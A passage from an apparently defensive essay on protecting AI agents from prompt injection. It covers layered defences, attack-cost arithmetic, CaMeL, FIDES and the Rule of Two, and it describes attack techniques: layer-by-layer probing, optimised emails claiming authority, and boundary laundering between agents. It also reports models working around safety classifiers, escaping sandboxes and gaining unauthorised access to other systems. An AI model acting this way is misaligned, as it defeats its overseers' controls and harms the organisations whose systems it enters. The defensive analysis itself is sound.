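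A developer could also put the file-writing tool inside a sandbox, so that every write goes through the input check, the path check and the sandbox. In an invented example, 100 attacks reach the tool, of which 60 try to write outside the project folder and 40 try to change a file inside it. A correct path check stops the 60 and misses the 40, and so does a sandbox that permits writes to the same folder. The miss rate is 40% for each alone and for the two together, so their misses have a correlation of 1. The two layers share no code, but they miss the same attacks because both apply the same rule about where the tool may write.

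The sandbox is still useful because it could stop a write that the path check wrongly approved, for example if the check had a flaw like those in Anthropic's filesystem server. This works only if the company sets both boundaries correctly. If both read the permitted folder from the same settings file, one wrong entry makes both boundaries wrong.

If the input check misses 30% of the attacks, regardless of where they try to write, it would let through 12 of the 40 attacks on files inside the folder and 18 of the 60 on files outside it. The path check would then stop those 18, so the two checks together would miss 12% of all attacks. That average combines a miss rate of 0% outside the folder with 30% inside it, so a stranger who tries to alter a competitor's price would still get past both checks 30% of the time. To lower that rate, the company needs a layer that examines something other than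 wording or location, such as one that compares each price in the summary with the value that ordinary code extracted from the original offer.

The company could measure its own stack by running every layer on every test attack, even after one layer has blocked it. Most systems stop at the first block, so their logs do not show whether later layers would have caught the attack. The company should count joint misses separately for each route and kind of harm, then attack the complete system, because layers may interfere with one another. It should also send ordinary offers through the whole stack and count how many get blocked.

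Such a test needs many cases. If none of 300 test attacks gets through, the true joint miss rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 1%, the rate expected from two independent layers that each miss 10%. A test with 30 cases could not distinguish 1% from the 4.9% expected at a correlation of 0.43.

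## The argument from the cost of attack

Testing might show that a stack of layers lets through one attack in a hundred. People who recommend layers usually accept that some attacks will succeed, and base their case on cost:

1. Each layer stops some attacks.
2. Getting past a layer takes effort, skill or luck.
3. Attackers have limited time, money and patience.
4. Layers therefore reduce the number of successful attacks, although none of them closes the route.

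*The Prompt Injection Problem*, manveerc's guide for companies that build agents, gives a typical version of the argument. It recommends having a second model review an agent's irreversible actions. The two models share weaknesses, as manveerc accepts, but the review is supposed to add enough friction to make a successful attack much more expensive.

The first premise holds for most layers, though five of the seven safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested hardly affected their main attack. The conclusion applies only to attackers whose budgets fall between the cost of an attack without the layer and the cost with it. The layer makes no difference to attackers who would have failed anyway, or to those willing to meet the higher cost. For prompt injection, the cost depends largely on how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed.

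### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The average number of attempts needed for the first success is 1/p.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 57% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

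The 8% in the first row is a measured figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 describes tests with an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan, which revises its injections as it goes. The model was operating a computer through its graphical interface, with extra safeguards switched on and time to reason before acting. A single attempt succeeded 8.0% of the time. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded at least once in 50.0% of the scenarios. (manveerc reports the second figure as the result of "unbounded attempts", which is wrong.)

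The formula predicts near-certain success after 200 attempts, so these attempts can't have been independent and equally likely to succeed, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. If attacks can never succeed in half the scenarios and succeed 16% of the time in the other half, the average is still 8%. But the chance of a success within ten attempts is then 41% instead of 57%, and it never rises above 50% however long the attacker continues. A failed attempt is evidence that the scenario is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to fail too.

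When difficulty varies like this and stays fixed between attempts, the formula overstates the attacker's chances. It understates them if the attacker learns from each failure and so has a better chance on the next attempt. Real attempts involve both effects, so a developer has to measure the chance of success after many attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

The 8% figure is the success rate of an attack, and most tasks contain no attack. But manveerc misapplies it by multiplying it by 50 tasks a day, concluding that an agent would fall to about four injections daily. If one task in a thousand contained an injection this effective, 50 tasks a day would produce one success about every 250 days.

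### One attempt and two hundred

Later tests show that a layer can perform differently against a single attempt than against many. The table gives figures for Claude Fable 5.1 from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 1 September 2026). Anthropic has since upgraded the model to Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded, without and with safeguards | Scenarios with a success, without and with safeguards |
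|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% and 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% and 12.80% | 38 and 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% and 0.07% | 2 and 2 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 2.64% and 0% | 10 and 0 of 110 |

In the first three rows, the safeguards are probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browser test adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

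Against the stronger coding attacker, the probes stopped more than three-quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but they protected only two more of the 40 scenarios. If all the scenarios were equally hard, a success would take about two attempts without the probes and about eight with them. That difference would matter to an attacker with one attempt but would hardly affect one with 200. For another model, Claude Opus 5, the probes cut the success rate per attempt from 91% to 18% but protected no additional scenarios.

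Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios it later attacked. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The stranger who writes to the purchasing company fits this description. On a benchmark of attacks collected from public competitions, which nobody had adapted to Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time.

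The browser result is the best in the table, but the attacks in that test came from earlier work against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and weren't adapted to the safeguards. No attack succeeded in any of the 110 scenarios, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true success rate of about 3% of scenarios.

The first two rows cover the same scenarios and differ only in the attacker. Gray Swan trained the stronger attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate per attempt against Claude Sonnet 5 was 19.5%, compared with 0.3% for the weaker one. A rate near zero may therefore mean only that little effort went into the attack. For example, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 in coding had a 0% success rate when the model reasoned before acting, and manveerc concluded that structured inputs made coding environments safe. The results for later models make that explanation doubtful.

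### When an attacker can tell which layer refused

Feedback from the layers changes the number of attempts an attacker needs more than adding a layer does. Suppose an attack has to pass two independent layers, and each lets through 1% of the versions an attacker might try. One version in 10,000 passes both, so an attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 10,000 attempts on average.

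If the attacker can tell which layer refused, they can work on the layers one at a time. They need about 100 attempts to find an attack that passes the first layer, and about 100 more to find one that also passes the second. The attempts add instead of multiplying, so the total is about 200. With three such layers, it would be about 300 instead of a million.

This calculation assumes that the part of an attack that got past the first layer keeps working while the attacker changes the rest. If the changes needed to pass the second layer make the attack fail the first, the effort required lies somewhere between the two totals. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) found that layered safeguards that resisted ordinary attacks could still fail against an attack designed for layered defences.

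A company can keep the cost of an attack near the higher figure by giving outsiders the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the request. Its own logs should still record the details. With identical refusals, though, an employee whose harmless request is blocked will not know what to correct.

The stranger in the purchasing example doesn't see refusals, but the model normally receives an error message when software rejects a tool call, and it may try another way of reaching the same goal. One injected paragraph can therefore lead to several attempts in a single run, each informed by the last refusal, without the attacker being present. Models sometimes look for ways around obstacles even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic's monitoring of its staff's use caught rare cases in which the model behind Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks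 to finish the user's task. The purchasing company could end a run after two or three refusals and have somebody review it.

### Detection limits the number of attempts

Without detection, an attacker with unlimited attempts and any real chance of success will eventually get through. Let q be the chance that the company notices a failed attempt and stops the attacker for good. If attempts are independent, the chance that the attacker succeeds before that happens is

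p / (p + (1 − p)·q)

| Success rate per attempt | Nothing noticed | One failure in ten noticed | Half of failures noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 47% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

Blocking and detection make each other more useful. A layer that reduces the success rate per attempt from 8% to 1% doesn't change the eventual outcome if nobody reads the alerts, but it cuts the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding from 15% to 2% if the company notices half of the failed attempts. This supports the US National Security Agency's condition that each mechanism should detect attacks as well as block them.

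Stopping an attacker "for good" is the hard part, because a blocked sender can write again from another address. The company's response has to protect against later attempts too, for instance by repairing the weakness that the failed attack was testing. Failed attacks have to prompt this response, because a successful injection may look like ordinary work in the logs.

### One bypass, many victims

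The most damaging objection to the cost argument is that attackers can spread the cost over many victims. Anthropic points out that an attacker does not need to choose a target, because the same email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that follows its instructions.

Suppose finding a bypass takes 10,000 attempts at one cent each, or $100, and a successful attack on one company brings in $50. Attacking that company alone loses money. But if a thousand companies use the same assistant with the same layers, the cost of finding the bypass falls to ten cents per company. A popular product must therefore cost much more to attack than a system that only one company uses.

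Supporters of layers can reply that attacks often fail when moved to another system. In the browser test, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded in only 0.28% of attempts on Sonnet 5, even without the extra safeguards. But when Zhang and colleagues tested web agents, most attack pages worked unchanged on other models. The companies in the example all use the same product, so they would get little protection from differences between systems.

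A better reply is that mass attacks are easier to notice. One alert recipient can report the email, and the vendor can then repair the product for everyone. This helps only if the repair arrives before most of the attacks do. PandasAI's repair took several months and more than one attempt.

### AI may make attacks cheaper

The third premise, that attackers have limited resources, is still true, but AI lets them do more with those resources. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Several OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

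During outside testing of Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners also saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. The partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same exploit. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. Neither case shows how much effort an outside attacker would need to get a similar result.

An attack takes more work than finding a flaw, so attacks may not rise in proportion to the number of known flaws. But if attackers kept exploiting the same share of flaws, doubling the number discovered would double the number exploited.

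Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but this protects nobody until someone repairs the flaws. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the latest version of Anthropic's restricted model is better at finding flaws.

Flaws in ordinary software matter most for path checks and sandboxes, but measured resistance to injection can also fall as testers collect new attacks. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time. In the September card for Fable 5.1, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Some of the difference may come from other changes to the test. A company should still date any estimate of what an attack costs, and measure again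 when better attacks or models appear.

### What layers cost the defender

The argument from the cost of attack is about the burden on the attacker, but every layer also burdens the defender, partly by adding complexity. In the Fable 5.1 tests, for example, the model's software includes a classifier meant to prevent cybersecurity misuse. When the classifier flags a request, the software passes that request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

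In the coding test with the stronger attacker, a classifier meant to stop misuse by customers sent about 64% of requests to an older model instead of Fable 5.1. Every successful attack went through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. The classifier therefore seems to have weakened the defence against injection. However, the requests that set it off may also have contained the strongest attacks, and the older model did no worse than Fable 5.1 on the benchmark of competition attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

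False blocks are another drawback. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's misuse classifiers will stop some harmless work, because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. For the purchasing company, a false block delays the summary and takes up the time of whoever handles the alert. An employee may also give up and paste the offers into an assistant with no protection.

Asking a person to approve each action works only while that person pays attention, even though it seems safer than an automatic block. Claude Code's users, for example, approved nearly every request they saw. If the purchasing assistant asked 200 times a day and each answer took ten seconds, an employee would spend more than half an hour a day mostly clicking "yes", and would be likely to miss a harmful request. Adding more requests can therefore weaken the approval layer.

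manveerc's remedy is to sort actions by how easily someone can undo them. The agent reads and drafts freely, while a person reviews only actions such as payments, deletions and sent emails. In one illustration, an agent handles 200 low-risk drafts in a day and a person reviews 15 risky ones. Anthropic has made a different choice for Claude Code, where a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls is now on by default. A classifier doesn't get tired, but attackers can study it, and it will make the same mistake every time.

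The last drawback of adding a layer is false confidence. Suppose a second layer halves the success rate of attacks, and this reassures the company enough to connect the assistant to a system where a successful attack would do ten times as much damage. The company's expected loss is now five times what it was before it added the layer.

A good layer is still useful, but a company should compare what each layer stops with the work it creates. A layer with no measurable effect is worse than none because it adds work.

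### When a higher cost is enough

Whether raising the cost of attack is enough depends mainly on whether the company can repair the damage. Suppose the purchasing company receives 300 injections a year, each with a 1% chance of getting past every layer. About three should succeed each year, and if each of those costs $2,000 to put right, the expected annual loss is $6,000. The company can reasonably use that figure to decide whether another layer is worth its price.

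The same success rate is unacceptable if one success would ruin the company. With 300 attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year is 95%. Reducing the rate to 0.01% lowers that to 3%, but the chance over ten years is still 26%, assuming that attacks don't get better. For a loss that the company cannot survive or reverse, the cost argument supports adding layers but doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

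Many harms fall between these two cases because they become permanent only after some time. The company's payment program reads the list of approved suppliers every Friday. If someone compares the list with a protected copy before each payment run, the company can restore an altered entry and lose nothing. A comparison at the end of the month would find the change only after the money had gone. Alerts and backups should therefore let the company find and reverse a change before the harm becomes permanent, and the company can test whether they do by altering a test entry and measuring how long the change lasts.

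A system can record an attack without anyone detecting it in time. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed old transcripts of its own security tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. No outside attacker had caused these incidents, but evidence of an attack might go unnoticed in transcripts in the same way.

Some losses can't be reversed. A company can revoke a stolen password, but it can't take back a confidential price once a competitor has seen it. Detection can help prevent such a loss only by catching failed attempts before one succeeds, and an unknown attacker may succeed on the first attempt.

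The purchasing company can accept layers that only raise the cost of changing a price in a summary, as long as a buyer checks the original offer before signing an order. For the list of approved suppliers, it would do better to remove the assistant's write access to the file, because that protection doesn't depend on how much an attacker is willing to spend.

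## Designs that remove a route instead of guarding it

Taking away the purchasing assistant's write access to one file removes one route. The main alternative to stacking partial layers applies the same idea to a whole agent. Its supporters assume that a model will sometimes obey instructions in untrusted text, so they design the surrounding software to keep that text from triggering a dangerous operation.

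### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with an example about email. For the purchasing assistant's monthly summary, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools. It never sees any supplier's text.
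2. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens each offer, extracts what the summary needs and saves the result under a stated file name.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it opens an offer, it stores the text in a variable whose contents the planning model cannot see.
4. To get a price out of the text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, which goes into another variable.
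5. The interpreter tags every value with its origin and with the people who may read it. A price taken from an offer inherits the offer's tags. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a looser use of the word than Hardy's.
6. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the arguments and their tags. It allows the call or refuses it, and the software can ask the user about a refused call.

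Willison had proposed the two models in 2023 without the tags and policies, and the DeepMind researchers found a gap in that design. If a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address in some meeting notes, someone who can edit the notes can change the address. With tags, the interpreter can trace the address to the notes, and a policy can require the user's approval for an unfamiliar recipient.

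CaMeL would protect the purchasing company against attacks that the company's three layers let through. The stranger's paragraph could not make the assistant overwrite a competitor's offer, because the program contains no call that does so. The company could also have the quarantined model read each offer separately and use ordinary code to assemble the table. The paragraph could then falsify the details of the offer it sits in, but not a competitor's price.

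### What CaMeL costs

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that CaMeL and similar designs reduce the number of tasks completed on the AgentDojo benchmark by up to 30%. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, running every agent under CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

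They measured security on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, with 949 attacks per model and setting. The last column is for multi-CaMeL, their extension of the design to groups of agents.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
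| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off all policies, so these figures show the effect of separating the plan from the data. With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 completed fewer tasks, and CaMeL stopped no attack that would otherwise have succeeded, which shows why some developers doubt that it is worth its drawbacks. But the benchmark's attacks were not adapted to GPT-5.5, and Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition in which attackers succeeded against every frontier model they faced.

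Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an offer refers to a separate file for its prices, an ordinary agent can open that file, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it. In other cases, one agent could not find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period instead, and the program continued without detecting the error. Developers also have to document the format of every tool's output, because the planning model writes code to process that output without seeing an example.

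Agents that operate a computer through its screen lose more performance, because they normally look at the result of each click before choosing the next. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their performance under a similar design, even with five attempts per task.

### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES lets an agent change its plan as it goes, but the agent loses permissions in exchange. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how FIDES uses information-flow control, a method from the 1970s that attaches security labels to data and restricts where the data may go. The method resembles taint analysis, but it also covers secrecy and blocks forbidden actions while the agent runs.

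Each value has two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the value. If the agent derives z from x and y, then

- z is trusted only if x and y are both trusted
- readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose the company's buyers may read the offers from suppliers A and B, but each supplier may read only its own. Only the buyers may read both, so the assistant may not send a comparison of the two offers to either supplier.

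FIDES enforces two main policies. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the model decided on it without having seen untrusted data. The second permits a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents. Developers can apply either policy or both to a tool.

Like CaMeL, FIDES keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model cannot see. The planning model may open a variable when it has to, but from then on FIDES treats everything the model decides as untrusted and blocks consequential actions. The planning model can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an offer includes a new price list. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit of information, so a policy may let the agent act on it, although whoever wrote the text could still choose which answer the agent gets.

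Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With policies, none succeeded against either. (AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers rejected after checking them by hand.) The share of ordinary tasks completed shows what those policies cost:

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
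|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text in variables recovered some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Some of the remaining failures were intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

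Kolluri and colleagues object to comparisons like this one because the unprotected agent is scored as if it could do anything without asking, whereas real products often require a person to approve consequential actions. They therefore also counted how many approvals each design needs. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, extends FIDES by giving the planning model knowledge of the labels and policies, so it can avoid steps that would require approval. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

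PRUDENTIA can also prompt a person to endorse a document, which makes the document trusted. One endorsement of a ten-item to-do list replaces ten separate approvals. This saves time, but a careless answer then does more harm. An employee who endorses an offer without noticing the stranger's paragraph has approved every later action that the paragraph leads to.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

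CaMeL and FIDES are of little use to someone who connects ready-made tools to a commercial assistant, because that person cannot rebuild the agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offers a simpler test: whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, so Willison advises never combining all three. A way to communicate with the outside world is easy to overlook, because loading an image or showing a link for the user to click can send data out.

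The purchasing assistant has the first two. If it has no email tool and its sandbox blocks the network, it lacks the third, so the stranger cannot obtain the company's confidential prices. But the trifecta concerns only theft, so an assistant that lacks one of the three could still add a false entry to the list of approved suppliers.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that case too. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes something or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. The purchasing assistant has all three, so the company would have to remove one.

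| Property given up | How the company could do it | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Let it read only documents that employees wrote | The suppliers' offers, and with them its purpose |
| Sensitive data and systems | Open each offer in a separate session with no other files | Comparing offers with each other or with past prices |
| Changes and external communication | Show the summary on screen and have an employee save it | Saving and editing files unattended |

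The third option gives up the least. But the rule applies to one session at a time, so next month's session must treat this summary as untrustworthy input, even though an employee saved it.

Meta does not claim that the rule prevents lesser harms, such as false statements in an agent's answer. It also warns that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

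### What the designs guarantee

Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's central guarantee control-flow integrity. The user's request and other trusted information determine a plan, and the agent can call only the tools in that plan, in an order the plan allows. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the agent takes but cannot add a new one. If the company also writes policies, every tool call must satisfy them.

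FIDES guarantees that no tool call violates a policy. For confidentiality, Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, which means that secret data does not flow directly to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. An observer might still infer something about that data from which tools the agent uses or when it uses them.

For the purchasing company, these guarantees depend on several assumptions:

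- The employee's request, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions contain nothing from an attacker.
- The tools do what their descriptions say.
- Untrusted data has the right label when it enters the system.
- The policies forbid everything that the company would consider harmful.
- The enforcing software has no relevant errors, and no tool call can bypass it.

Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds no matter how many times an attacker tries or whether they deceive the quarantined model, but it does not ensure that the summary is true.

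### Wrong labels and policies

Deciding which data to label as trusted takes judgement. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, which it is for many companies, but the purchasing company's database holds names and notes that suppliers typed themselves. If the company labelled the whole database as trusted, a stranger's text would become trusted once it entered the database, as in second-order injection.

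Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. According to Willison, the DeepMind researchers list this work as a limitation of CaMeL, along with the risk that users tire of approval requests. Willison has two decades of experience in application security and still finds such policies hard to think through.

CaMeL's policies cannot express some sensible rules. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, point out that a CaMeL policy checks one tool call when the agent makes it. The purchasing company might want a buyer to receive a notice after every change to the list of approved suppliers. No single call violates that rule, because the violation is a notice that was never sent.

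CaMeLoT checks the whole program before running it. It turns the program into a diagram of every possible sequence of steps, then uses a model checker, a tool that searches such diagrams exhaustively, to look for a sequence that breaks a rule. If the checker finds one, CaMeLoT describes it to the planning model, which can repair the program. Checking first also avoids running a long plan that a policy would have stopped at the last step. The diagram simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs.

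### Errors in the enforcing software

Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Garby, Gordon and Sands found errors in CaMeL's interpreter. The interpreter can fail to track influence that passes through a decision. Suppose a program marks a delivery as "not urgent" and changes the mark only if the supplier's offer mentions a deadline. If the offer mentions none, the mark keeps its original value and its trusted label, even though the supplier determined that value by leaving the deadline out. A policy that relies on the label would then allow an action it should have refused.

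The same researchers found that information could leak when CaMeL retried a program after a policy had stopped it, because each failure reveals something about the data. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, but it inherits the first error. Developers can correct such mistakes without changing the design, and the interpreter is much smaller and easier to examine than a language model. Until the mistakes are corrected, the guarantee applies to the design but only partly to the software a company would install.

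### When one agent instructs another

Connecting several protected agents can also break the guarantee. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected each of them. The coordinating agent never acted on the injected text from the database, but it included that text in its request to the third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added an unauthorised step to its plan.

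When text passes from one agent to another, it loses its untrusted status. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Every attack that still succeeded when each agent used CaMeL was of this kind. They also prove that, in any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted source, some user request will let untrusted data shape the plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return.

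Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data derived from tool output can pass only through the variables, which the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. Performance on the maintenance tasks was 3.2 percentage points lower than when each agent was protected separately, though the difference was less than one point for the two strongest models.

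### Harmful content within a permitted plan

Suppose the program for the monthly summary leaves out expired offers. A stranger who altered a competitor's offer could make the quarantined model report a past expiry date, and the summary would omit that offer. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* calls this branch steering, because the attacker picks a path that the plan already contains. The risk remained even with additional defences.

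The danger depends on what the branches do. If the worst branch leaves out an offer, a buyer can notice by comparing the number of offers received with the number in the table. A branch that pays an invoice needs better protection, such as a policy that checks the invoice against the company's own order.

A false price also passes through, because no rule about origins can distinguish it from a true one in the same document.

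### When the plan has to depend on the document

A plan fixed in advance does not suit open requests such as "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", because the right actions depend on what the suppliers' messages say. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks in AgentDojo and found that the right actions depended on the data in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks and about 43% of the banking and messaging tasks.

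*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that such tasks will become more common and that separating data from instructions does not solve them. The paper starts from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which the same flow of information can be proper in one setting and improper in another. Suppose a supplier's offer says that the head of purchasing has approved the supplier's new bank details. That statement is not an instruction, and whether the agent should act on it depends on whether it is true. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore genuine approvals.

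The proof compares a situation in which the approval is real with one in which an attacker has invented it but everything the agent can observe is the same. If the agent acts on what it observes with probability q, it wrongly refuses a genuine request with probability 1 − q and carries out a false one with probability q. These error rates add up to 1 for any q, so making the agent more cautious only exchanges one error for the other.

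The proof does not show that such a pair of situations always exists. If the company keeps a register of approvals that only the head of purchasing can change, the assistant can check it and tell the two situations apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept this, but reply that attackers can invent an unlimited range of claims, while each verification method covers only some. The "always" in their title therefore applies to agents that must act on claims they cannot check. A company can avoid the problem by not letting an agent act on such claims, but the agent then cannot act on the genuine ones either.

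Their experiments show how poorly models and detectors judge these claims. They wrote 4,200 pairs of emails, with the two emails in each pair differing only in a clause that, in one version, claimed the assistant already had authority to reply. Two detectors from Meta could barely distinguish the versions, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. In a second test, the user asked only for a summary, but a Llama model sent an unauthorised reply to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority. A version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection replied to 88.2% of them.

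In a third test, another model rewrote the emails over repeated attempts, mostly by inventing more convincing evidence of permission. At least one attempt succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails.

These results are better evidence against relying on a model's judgement than against CaMeL. The users in the third test had asked for something that didn't involve sending email. A planning model that saw only those requests would have had no reason to include a call that sends email, so the invented permission would have had no effect. The argument does count against CaMeL when the user asks the agent to decide which emails to reply to.

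### Fixed rules, trained models or both

The best argument for relying on fixed rules is that attackers can try repeatedly. Willison calls a 99% detection rate a failing grade in application security, because an attacker looks for the remaining 1%. A fixed rule that covers an attack stops it every time, but it also limits what the agent can do. According to the paper on design patterns, which Willison also quotes, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models, and the remedy is to build agents for particular purposes.

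The case for better-trained models plus monitoring is that many people want a general-purpose agent, and models are improving. GPT-5.5 withstood every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark with no loss of completed tasks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that showing Claude Sonnet 4.6 earlier examples of what a user had delegated cut the share of out-of-scope requests it carried out from 29.9% to 7.0%. In another test, it sent unapproved messages outside the organisation in 6% of scenarios, and in none once the user had said that such messages needed approval.

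But the requests in those tests were not optimised to deceive the model. Emails optimised to do so had a 96.7% success rate against the same model. Monitoring can limit the damage only if somebody can reverse the action in time.

A third group combines fixed rules with checks that examine content. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat fixed controls, model training and monitoring as separate parts of one system. Meta describes its rule as a supplement to other protections, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that a model should reason about context while other software verifies the claims. Both approaches are needed because fixed rules determine which operations a stranger's text can influence, but within those limits only a check that examines content has a chance of noticing a false price or an invented approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid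 credential does not establish which actions somebody has authorised.

Combining fixed rules with probabilistic checks is clearly better than using either alone, provided that the checks can only add restrictions. A model that reviews tool calls may refuse a call that the rules allow. If it may also approve calls that the rules forbid, the rules no longer guarantee that those calls are blocked, because an attacker only needs to deceive the model.

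The purchasing company can produce its monthly summary from a plan fixed in advance, because it knows which details the summary needs. When the instruction is "deal with whatever the suppliers are asking for", the assistant can list each supplier's request next to any matching entry in the approvals register, and an employee can choose which requests to carry out. This is slower than letting the assistant act alone, and the employee has to read the list carefully.
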